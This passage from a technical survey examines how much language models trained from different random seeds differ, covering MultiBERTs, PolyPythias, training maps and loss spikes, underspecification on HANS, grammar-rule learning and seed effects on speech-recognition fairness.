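The result also shows that comparing a single pair of models could easily mislead. The difference between the two seeds that the team examined closely, 0.203, was larger than the average effect of continued training. A researcher might compare one ordinary model with one from a different seed that had undergone continued training. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.11, the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.16, about as large as the average effect. Roughly 15% of such comparisons would suggest that continued training increases bias.

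Pairing avoids most of this problem, and it can help with claims about scale even though a small model and a large one cannot form a pair. A researcher can measure a treatment's effect at each size by comparing models before and after it, then compare the two effects, even if only one large model exists. The effect may still vary between seeds, as it did in BERT, where continued training reduced the bias for most seeds but not all.

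Two runs do not form a pair just because they share a seed number. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit of one starting weight produces nearly all the variation seen between runs, so two runs from scratch on different text may have little in common even if they start with the same weights. The MultiBERTs paper therefore treats the fully retrained models as unpaired.

### Later findings from the same models

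Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, used the public models to test more directly how gender bias varied between seeds. They gave BERT sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank. For each of five seeds, they averaged the results over checkpoints from the second half of training. Even after this averaging, the correlation between two seeds' scores was only about 0.60, so a profession with a strong male bias in one model often had a much weaker one in another.

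The scores also kept fluctuating late in training, when further steps hardly improved the model. Tang and Jiang caution that fill-in-the-blank scores have no direct relation to the bias a model shows in a practical task. Still, their measure is quite different from Winogender's, and both depended heavily on the pretraining seed.

Knowledge of grammar seems to vary less between seeds. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) followed five seeds through training using probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. Across nine language tasks, the probes' scores generally differed little between seeds. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) also reports that models learn similar rules of syntax regardless of their starting weights and data order.

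The probes, however, were very different. Each probe picks out certain directions in the model's internal space, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the angle between the directions for the same task in two models. The directions coincide at 0° and have nothing in common at 90°. Between models trained from different seeds, the angles were consistently above 80°. When the researchers retrained the early part of a run from the same starting weights on slightly different text, the angle between the new and original directions was about 60°.

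These angles are hard to interpret because a model's internal axes, like its attention heads, are numbered arbitrarily. Two models could store the same information along different axes and still produce an angle near 90°. Models with the same starting weights begin with the same axes, which may explain their smaller angle. The angles do show that a direction found in one model can't be used unchanged in a model trained from another seed.

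Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, allowed for this by training a small reversible network to translate one model's representation of a sentence into another's. They measured the remaining distance between the translation and the other model's actual representation. Across all 25 models, this distance was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6 and rose from 0.03 to more than 0.06 in layers 7 to 12. Fine-tuning left the early layers alike but roughly doubled the largest distance in the later ones. Ren and colleagues also fed the translated output of one fine-tuned model's last layer into another model's classifier. Accuracy on MNLI was about 76%, compared with 34% for random labels, so the translation preserved much of the information the classifier used.

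Translation between models works less well when it is limited to renumbering attention heads and other components. Verma and Elbayad (2024) tried to match five of the models this way in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*. The best match for a head was often at a different position in the layer, which is direct evidence that head numbers carry no meaning across seeds. Even after matching, the average correlation between corresponding features was no higher than 0.3.

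The researchers also blended two models' weights in varying proportions. When they blended the attention weights without any matching, the highest loss among the blends exceeded the two models' average loss by 4.31. Matching the heads first reduced this excess only to 3.71. The models therefore differ in more than the numbering of their heads. They still have a good deal in common under a more flexible translation, so whether two seeds "learned the same thing" depends on which differences a researcher ignores.

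### One size and one old design

All 25 MultiBERTs are the same size, so they show how much a result varies between seeds but not whether it holds in a larger model. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) also found instability in the smaller BERT-Medium. Accuracy on two out-of-distribution tests varied markedly across 100 versions of the model, which combined ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds.

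BERT's design is a more serious limitation. BERT is an encoder, which turns a whole passage into internal representations, and it usually needs a separate classifier for each task. Most current language models generate text one token at a time and follow written instructions. The Winogender figures come from a classifier on top of BERT, so a model that generates its answers as text may not show a similar spread.

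*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found a milder version of the same contrast in newer language models. The study fine-tuned each model with three seeds and measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. Bias scores varied only somewhat more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. But for some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher score. Averages over the seeds were more dependable, and correlated strongly with the scores of a fully fine-tuned model. These comparisons varied only the fine-tuning seed, whereas most of the spread in BERT's Winogender scores came from pretraining.

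## How alike are fifty small language models trained from different seeds?

PolyPythias is a public set of fifty small language models, with ten training seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Unlike the MultiBERTs, these models generate text one token at a time and vary in size, so researchers can compare the effect of the seed with the effect of size. At each size, average scores and learning curves were similar across seeds, but answers to individual questions often differed, and two of the ten largest models went wrong during training.

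### Ten seeds at five sizes

To build the set, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained nine new copies of each of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Every run lasts 143,000 steps and covers about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English documents. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that.

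The training seed changes the starting weights and the batches of text. The training software shuffles whole documents, joins them end to end and cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens. Each seed therefore produces different sequences, rather than the same sequences in a new order.

The release also includes six extra models with 160 million parameters. According to the documentation, three differ from the original Pythia model only in their data and three only in their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compares the saved files and finds that the second group does not vary the starting weights. The weights differ from the original's at step 0 but match them exactly at step 1, as if something had reset them. With the same weights and data, the three runs should have repeated the original. They did not, because Adam, the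 training method, keeps running averages of past corrections, and these still contained a correction calculated from the discarded weights.

By the end of training, that small disturbance had moved the three models' weights about as far from the original's as using different data did. Summers and Dinneen likewise found that a one-bit change was enough to make models diverge.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* found slightly larger deviations among the data-only runs, but that result is little evidence about the effect of starting weights, because the supposed weights-only runs differed only by this early disturbance. Researchers also cannot isolate starting weights by pairing a data-only run with the full run of the same seed number, because Tang and colleagues found that the data orders do not match. They therefore trained two new models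 with different starting weights and the original data order.

They also repeated the original run with the same starting weights and data order, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32. To compare models, they measured how strongly one model picks up another's preference for an animal when trained on lists of numbers the other generated. The transfer between the original and its repeat was only about as strong as between models that share starting weights but not data order. A published seed number is therefore not enough to recreate a particular Pythia model on different hardware.

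### Similar scores and learning curves

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight tasks. On four of them, models of every size did about as well as random guessing, so agreement between seeds on those tasks isn't evidence of stability. The other four cover easy science questions (ARC Easy and SciQ), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). Larger models scored higher on these, and accuracy at each size was consistent across seeds except for the two failed runs.

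The models also learned at similar times. Scores began to move away from chance around step 1,000. Most knowledge of grammar and word meaning appeared between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and most of the improvement on the tasks came between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

To see what the models represented internally, the researchers trained probes for seven language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and recognizing names. They followed three measures through training:

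- the probe's score, which shows how much information about the task it can extract
- the codelength ratio, which shows how compactly the probe can encode the answers compared with one trained on an untrained model
- the angle between the probes from two successive checkpoints, which shows how much the representation has moved

For each size, they joined the values for all tasks and checkpoints into one series, then correlated the series between sizes. The average correlations were 0.99 for the score, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the angle. They concluded that the stability of smaller models' representations strongly indicates how stable larger models' representations are.

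These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they look. A correlation doesn't reflect the level of the scores, and it depends heavily on the initial rise from chance, which every model shows. Suppose a small model scores 10, 50, 60 and 55 at four checkpoints, and a large one scores 10, 55, 75 and 80. Their correlation is 0.97, even though the small model gets worse at the end while the large one is still improving. Joining seven tasks into one series can raise the correlation further, because a task that is hard for every size lowers all the series at the same points.

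The sizes also share a learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rises during the first 1,430 steps and then falls for most of the run. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the angle roughly follows this schedule, peaking at about step 2,000. A lower learning rate changes any model less at each step, so the angles would shrink together even if the models were learning different things. The correlation of 0.94 is therefore weak evidence that small models represent large ones. The schedule affects the other two measures less directly. It can affect how fast a probe's score rises, but it cannot by itself put information about parts of speech into a model.

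Tang and colleagues partly tested the schedule's effect by accident. They repeated the original 160-million-parameter run on two versions of the training software before noticing that the versions handle the learning rate differently. The old version reaches its minimum rate at around step 115,000 and stays there, while the new one keeps lowering the rate until the end. The model trained on the old version developed the ability to transmit preferences to a copy of itself much as the original did, while the one trained on the new version improved much less. This is one run per schedule and an unusual measure, but it suggests that some of the similarity between Pythia models comes from their common schedule. Training the small and large models on different schedules would show how much.

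### Different answers behind similar scores

Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models answer 200 questions with four options each, and each model chooses every option equally often. They would agree on 50 questions by chance. If they agree on 125, kappa is (125 − 50)/(200 − 50) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

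At the end of training, kappa between seeds was only about 0.5. In the example, that means two models would answer three questions in eight differently. MultiBERTs models agreed on 90.1% of MNLI questions, which have three options, giving a kappa of about 0.85, but those models were fine-tuned for the task and were usually right.

A kappa of 0.5 still means the models learned a good deal in common. If two models each got half of the four-option questions right and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on only a third of the questions, for a kappa of 0.11. The PolyPythias models must tend to get the same questions right, choose the same wrong answers, or both. A researcher can expect a model trained from another seed to repeat many of one model's answers, but not enough to treat any single answer as a property of the training recipe.

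Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had learned little, then fell to 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues say this is probably because all the models start by choosing the same wrong default answers. High agreement between seeds can therefore come from a shared crude strategy, such as favouring common words.

The researchers also compared each run's checkpoints with its own final checkpoint. Agreement was about 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then rose until the end, so late checkpoints of one run resemble each other more than they resemble a run from another seed. Heineman and colleagues use variation between checkpoints as a substitute for variation between seeds. For individual answers, this would therefore understate the effect of retraining, though it may work better for the overall scores they apply it to.

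Measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds, as they did in BERT. The timing of changes during training was more regular. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender and at the same time shifted suddenly towards words for men, such as "man", in simple sentences. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the spread in bias scores comes from small, poorly written benchmarks rather than real differences between models. That is plausible, but in BERT part of the spread was real. Splitting each benchmark in half, as Jordan did with images, would help to test their explanation.

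### Two runs that went wrong

Two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. To look for outlier runs, van der Wal and colleagues calculated how many standard deviations each run's final accuracy was from the mean of the ten seeds on each of the four informative tasks. They report that only these two runs, out of fifty, were more than two standard deviations from the mean.

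This rule is crude with ten runs, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. If two runs fail equally badly and the other eight score the same, each failure lies exactly two standard deviations below the mean, however badly the two runs fail. The paper's regression results imply that seed 4 was about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, averaged over the tasks, and seed 3 only about 0.6. But the other eight runs clustered tightly just above the mean. Without seed 4, seed 3 would be roughly 2.6 standard deviations below the mean of the remaining nine.

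Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) also found the same two outliers, without using any benchmark. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, they calculated the probability that each model assigns to each of about 10,000 passages from the Pile, and used these probabilities to estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. Most of the 410-million-parameter seeds differed from the original model by about 0.11 bits per byte of text. Seeds 3 and 4 were much further from all the others, so their failure affected their predictions on ordinary text, not only their scores on four tests. Seed 3 also behaved unusually in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, a study of which training texts moved a model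 towards its final weights.

The suite cannot show whether unlucky data or unlucky starting weights caused the failures, because each seed changes both. A bad batch of text could trigger a failure, but it may not be the whole explanation. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, provoked spikes in small models with unusually high learning rates. Skipping the batches that triggered the spikes only delayed further spikes, so the state of the weights or of the training method must also have contributed. PolyPythias used ordinary learning rates, so its spikes may have a different cause.

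It is also unclear whether larger models fail more often. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters failed, and none of the forty at smaller sizes did. But if every run were equally likely to fail, two failures would both fall at the same size 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate at 410 million parameters is about 3% to 56%.

Whether to include the failed runs depends on the claim. Leaving them out reduces the seed spread of average accuracy at this size by more than four fifths. They belong in an estimate of how reliably the recipe works, but there is a reason to exclude them when predicting the properties of a finished large model. Developers of large models often respond to a spike by returning to an earlier checkpoint, skipping some data or changing the learning rate, so a finished large model may have been corrected during training in ways that the PolyPythias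 runs were not.

### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for signs of trouble in the weights themselves. Their method, the training map, divides a run into a few stages:

1. For every checkpoint, calculate 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and their variance.
2. Standardize each statistic across the ten seeds of the same size.
3. Fit a hidden Markov model. This assumes that a run moves between a small number of hidden states, each with its own typical statistics, and estimates which state each checkpoint is in and how likely each state is to follow another. The researchers used five states, numbered 0 to 4, for every size.
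4. Draw the states and the moves between them.

For 48 of the 50 runs, the map was a straight line from state 0 to state 4. The two failed runs had forks, meaning that they returned to an earlier state. Both left the usual path long before their accuracy dropped. They entered state 2 too early, skipped state 3 and moved to state 4, then fell back as their accuracy dropped sharply.

The table shows when the ordinary runs changed state, in thousands of steps, with the standard deviation across seeds. The last column shows how well a run's map predicts its final accuracy relative to other seeds of the same size.

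| Parameters | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 | R² for final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 | 0.75 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 | 0.64 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 410 million (times exclude seeds 3 and 4) | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 | 0.99 |

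The timing was very regular in models of up to 160 million parameters but not at 410 million, even when the failed runs are excluded. A researcher who had trained ten seeds at any smaller size would have been wrongly confident that the timing would be as regular at 410 million parameters.

To calculate R², the researchers counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state, then used a linear regression to predict final accuracy from these five counts. R² is the share of the variance in accuracy that the regression explains. With only ten runs, R² can easily be high by chance. The counts always add up to the same total, so only four can vary freely, and four meaningless predictors would give an R² of 4/9, or 0.44, on average and 0.75 or more about 9% of the time. Only the value for 410 million parameters stands out clearly, and both failures occurred at that size.

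### Predicting the largest models from smaller ones

*PolyPythias* tested whether maps fitted to smaller models could be used to predict the accuracy of the 410-million-parameter runs. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted the hidden Markov model to one smaller size, used it to assign the larger runs' checkpoints to states, and predicted each run's accuracy from the number of checkpoints in each state. R² was 0.97 with states from the 31- and 70-million-parameter models, 0.96 with those from the 160-million-parameter models, and 0.18 with those from the smallest models.

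The high R² values depend almost entirely on the two failed runs. The paper lists one figure per seed and labels these figures regression coefficients, but they sum to almost zero and reproduce each reported R², so they appear to be the predicted accuracies. If so, seed 4 alone accounts for about 80% of the variance. A rule based only on which two runs had failed, with the other eight given their average score, would reach an R² of about 0.98. The maps did no better, so there is no evidence that they could rank the eight successful runs.

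The small models also contributed less to the prediction than the paper's term for it, "zero-shot", suggests. They defined the states, but the researchers fitted the regression from states to accuracy on the 410-million-parameter runs, including those runs' final scores, and held back no runs to test it. Standardizing the statistics also requires several seeds of the larger size, which a developer who trains one large model does not have.

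Finally, the prediction became reliable only with at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the run, by which point a developer could test the model instead of predicting the result. The maps of the failed runs looked odd earlier, but the researchers saw this in hindsight, after fitting the states to complete runs.

States defined from models with 31 to 160 million parameters, none of which had failed, were enough to separate two failing larger runs from eight healthy ones. Healthy training seems to leave a similar pattern in the weights across these sizes, and a departure from that pattern may be a useful warning of failure. To test this properly, researchers would have to fix the states and the rule for spotting failure before applying them to new, unfinished runs.

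### From 14 million to 410 million parameters

The suite supports the first premise of the argument for seed tests, that models differing only in seed are more alike than models of different sizes, at least in the probabilities they assign to text. Kishino and colleagues found a KL divergence of 0.28 bits per byte between the original Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and 1.7 between those with 410 million and 6.9 billion. These are about 2.5 and 15 times the typical divergence between 410-million-parameter models that differ only in seed.

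The suite is good for testing claims about average accuracy on tasks that small models can do, and about roughly when during training basic knowledge of language appears. It has ten runs at each of five model sizes, which span a nearly thirtyfold range.

But some results that were stable across seeds changed with size even within this range. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell at every size except 410 million parameters, and it fell most in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this with earlier work on "saturation", in which a small model's internal representations have too few dimensions for the vocabulary it predicts. Someone who had trained only the four smaller sizes, forty runs in all, could reasonably have expected the same decline at 410 million.

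*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* ranked training texts by how far they moved a model towards its final weights and examined the lowest 5%. In all three seeds at 160 million parameters, the share of science and computing texts in this group tended to rise during training. In the two healthy seeds at 410 million, these texts were prominent early and became less so. Larger Pythia models broadly resembled the 410-million-parameter ones. The study suggests that small models may go through the same phases more slowly, in which case the 160-million-parameter runs end before the decline begins. Whatever the reason, the agreement between seeds at 160 million did not indicate that the trend would reverse in larger models.

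PolyPythias cannot show how much seeds matter above 410 million parameters, because the larger Pythia models have only one run each. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten models with 7 billion parameters trained from different seeds, but its checkpoints are not public. The suite also cannot show how seeds affect abilities that none of its models have. Models of every size were guessing on four tasks, including one that tests logical reasoning. Ten seeds per size are also too few to measure how often a rare outcome occurs. If 5% of runs behaved in some unusual way, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the ten runs did.

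## Why do models that agree on familiar data disagree on new kinds of data?

Several rules often fit the training data equally well. Models that learn different rules give the same answers on familiar data but different answers on new kinds of data where the rules differ. Since each rule gives the same training loss, the loss does not determine which one a model learns, but the training seed can.

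Suppose a model learns English verb agreement from sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is here" and "The keys to the cabinets are here". It could learn to match the verb to the subject or to the nearest noun, and both rules give the right verb in these sentences. The rules give different verbs only when one noun is singular and the other is plural, as in "The keys to the cabinet are here".

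Real training sets usually contain some sentences of that kind, but they may be too rare to matter much. Suppose they make up 2% of the data, half the runs learn each rule, and the models make no other errors. On familiar data, half the models score 100% and half score 98%, a seed spread of 1 point. On a test of only these sentences, half score 100% and half score 0%, a spread of 50 points.

### Underspecification

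D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 does not specify x, because many pairs of numbers satisfy it. The researchers found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

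Underspecification differs from cases in which the training data favour the wrong rule. In one such case, an image classifier for skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Because the ink helped predict the diagnosis, the most accurate model on those images would use it, and models trained from different seeds should all learn to rely on it.

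Retraining with different seeds helps to tell the two problems apart. If all seeds fail a test in the same way, the cause is something the runs share, such as the data. If some fail much worse than others, the procedure is underspecified. Every seed may have learned the same wrong rule, so a small spread between seeds on out-of-distribution (OOD) data does not always mean that the models generalize well.

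### One hundred fine-tunings of one BERT

The best-known example in language models comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained copy of BERT 100 times on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI questions, and pairs of runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

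The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that defeat common shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made only from its words. This often works in MNLI, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The table shows four kinds of pair for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

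| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
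| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

Guessing would give 50%, so a run that scored 0% followed the shortcut every time, and even the best runs only partly overcame it. Test-set noise explains little of the variation. Even with 100 swapped pairs, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points, while McCoy and colleagues measured 17.

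In the last row, by contrast, all 100 runs failed on the passive sentences, so the seeds agreed on the wrong answer. The cause may be MNLI, but it could also be the single pretrained BERT that all the runs shared.

D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed, producing five copies of BERT-Large that they fine-tuned 20 times each. Accuracy on MNLI again stayed within about a point, from 83.4% to 84.4%. Scores on HANS and eleven other difficult tests varied much more, and depended on both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seed. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy on MNLI and on HANS was only 0.07. For the other eleven tests, it was between −0.07 and 0.43.

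Quality on familiar and unfamiliar data may still be related despite these weak correlations. When 100 models score within a point of each other, much of their ranking may be luck with the test questions, which would weaken any correlation. But a researcher who picked the model with the best MNLI score would still have little idea how it would do on HANS. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result on such a test describes one checkpoint, not an architecture or a learning method.

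### Separate regions of the loss surface

The scores alone do not show whether the runs learned distinct rules or the same rule to different degrees. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for an answer in the weights of McCoy and colleagues' models. Like Verma and Elbayad, they blended the weights of two models in varying proportions:

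θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two models, and α runs from 0 to 1. If two models each have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.6, there is a barrier of 0.2 between them. If every blend has a loss of at most 0.4, the models lie in the same low region, or basin, of the loss surface (the loss as a function of all the weights).

The runs fell into two main groups, with low barriers within each group and high ones between them. Models in the smaller group treated a sentence largely as an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger group took account of sentence structure but used other shortcuts. For example, they were more likely than the smaller group to conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept, because "the artist slept" is a complete clause within the sentence.

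These runs all started from the same pretrained weights, unlike Verma and Elbayad's models, so different numbering was unlikely to have caused the barriers. Juneja and colleagues checked anyway, and the original numbering gave the best match they found.

Longer training would probably not have brought all the runs into the same group. Juneja and colleagues tracked runs during training on a related task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Runs near the border between groups sometimes drifted into the larger group, but runs near the middle of either group moved further into it.

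Models near the border between the two groups behaved a little like those on the other side, and the groups' scores on ordinary MNLI questions differed somewhat. The loss on familiar data may therefore weakly indicate which rule a model has learned, as in the invented example where 2% of sentences separated the rules. The result may not apply to every kind of network, since most earlier studies of image classifiers found only one basin.

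Runs that do well on HANS differ from runs that do badly mainly in their last layers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst runs on HANS pairs that defeat the shared-words shortcut, and joined the early layers of one run to the later layers of another. Joins in the first three quarters of the network hardly affected accuracy on MNLI. In the last quarter, joining a good run to a bad one lowered accuracy considerably, while joining two good runs or two bad ones did not. The test used only ordinary MNLI questions, so familiar data can reveal a difference between models if researchers compare their internal activity rather than their scores.

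### Two grammar tasks with two possible rules

Nobody knows exactly which competing rules MNLI's examples allow, because the dataset was not designed to study them. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) used two artificial tasks in which the competing rules are known. One is question formation, where a model turns a statement into a question, and the other is tense inflection, where it changes a sentence from the past to the present tense.

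Each task has a linear rule, which depends on word order, and a hierarchical rule, which depends on grammatical structure and is correct in English. For questions, the linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "does") to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary. For tense, the linear rule makes the verb agree with the most recent noun, while the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject.

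| | Question formation | Tense inflection |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | My zebra behind the peacock smiled. |
| Answer under both rules | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | My zebra behind the peacock smiles. |
| OOD test example | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. |
| Answer under the linear rule | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | My zebra behind the peacocks smile. |
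| Answer under the hierarchical rule | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? | My zebra behind the peacocks smiles. |

The training data and the in-distribution test contain only examples where the linear and hierarchical rules agree, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) test contains only examples where they differ. A model that always follows the linear rule therefore scores 100% on the in-distribution test and 0% on the OOD test, while one that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on both.

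Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on many versions of the data, usually with 50 seeds for each. Every model reached 100% accuracy on the in-distribution test, but out-of-distribution accuracy depended on how often the training data contained center-embedded sentences, in which one clause interrupts another. In "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here", the clause "that unlock the cabinet" separates the subject from its verb. In a right-branching sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end. A model can predict the verb in a right-branching sentence from neighbouring words, but in a center-embedded sentence it has to keep track of the subject across a clause of any length.

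The training questions could not include center-embedded sentences, because those would have revealed the correct rule. But the models also had a side task of repeating statements, which the researchers could vary freely. When the side task was missing or contained only right-branching statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When it contained only center-embedded statements, the models strongly favoured that rule. The statements therefore affected how the models formed questions, even though the training questions stayed the same.

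### How the training data set the seed spread

Qin and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of statement in five proportions. When one kind dominated, most runs learned the corresponding rule. When the mixture was less uniform, for example with 10% right-branching statements, some runs learned one rule, some learned the other, and many never settled on either. In the runs that never settled, out-of-distribution accuracy rose and fell throughout training, although in-distribution accuracy was stable.

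To measure this instability, the researchers used total variation, which is the average change in OOD accuracy between successive checkpoints:

TV = (1/|T|) × Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|

Acc_t is the accuracy at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of checkpoints. A full run has 150 checkpoints, one every 2,000 steps. If accuracy goes from 0.2 to 0.8, then 0.3, then 0.9, the changes are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 in size, and the total variation is their average, 0.57. A run that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 150 checkpoints has a total variation of less than 0.01, so the measure detects oscillation rather than ordinary learning.

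In question formation, all the stable runs ended near 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture. Less stable runs ended in between, so the results were clearly bimodal only when those runs were excluded. The final score of an unstable run also depends on when training happens to stop. A seed spread calculated from final checkpoints can therefore mix differences between runs with fluctuations within them. Testing several late checkpoints from each run would help to separate the two.

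For the stable runs, the seed spread follows directly from the share of runs that learn each rule. If a share *p* ends at 100% and the rest at 0%, then:

seed spread = 100 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) percentage points

The spread is 50 points if the runs split evenly, 30 if nine in ten learn the same rule, and zero if they all do. Which rule a particular run learns is due to chance, but how much the runs differ depends largely on the training data. Changing the data changes *p*, and therefore the spread, even if the model and the range of seeds stay the same.

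The variety of the data matters too. Qin and colleagues counted the number of different sentence structures among the copied statements. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" count as one structure, because only the words differ. With center-embedded statements, the results fell into three ranges:

- With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable but the models learned no general rule. They handled familiar structures correctly and guessed on very different ones.
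- With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable and the seeds disagreed.
- With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

The same pattern appeared when 99% of the statements were right-branching, except that varied data then led to the linear rule. Varied data therefore made models trained from different seeds agree on a general rule, but not necessarily the correct one.

These models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for larger models or models that learn many tasks. The type of network can also matter. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (2024) used a different ambiguous task, in which a model could learn either to count or to follow a hierarchical rule. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while transformers learned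 various rules depending on the seed and training settings.

### Speech and image models

The pattern persists in much larger models trained on real data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B with six seeds on 460 hours of audiobooks. Granite-Speech-2B is a speech-recognition system built around a language model of about 2 billion parameters. Its word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong, varied across seeds by only 0.04 points on new audiobook recordings but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

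All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed controlled only the data order and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Retraining four of the seeds without dropout left 78% to 96% of the spread between seeds on the four fairness measures checked. Most of the variation therefore probably came from the data order, although small differences in GPU arithmetic were not controlled.

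Models trained from different seeds also differed in how well they worked for different groups of speakers. On Fair-Speech, another set of recordings, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points across seeds. The 95% bootstrap interval from a single run, which leaves out the effect of retraining, was only 1.76 points wide. Enlarging the accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 made the bootstrap interval for the gap between accents nine times narrower but hardly changed the standard deviation across seeds. The variation across seeds therefore came from real differences between the models, not from noise in the test set.

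Adding training data sometimes increased the differences between seeds. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clear audiobook speech increased the seed spread by a factor of 1.37. Adding another 500 hours of more varied recordings mostly reduced it. Changing the seed had a larger effect than changing how strongly the system compressed audio on 23 of 30 fairness measures before this addition, and on 6 of 30 after it. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding about variety, but a direct comparison of clear and varied recordings, with the amount of data held constant, was inconclusive.

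The mismatch also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter version of the system. Across three seeds, error rates varied by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Three runs usually span a narrower range than six, so the smaller Common Voice range doesn't by itself show that the larger model was more stable.

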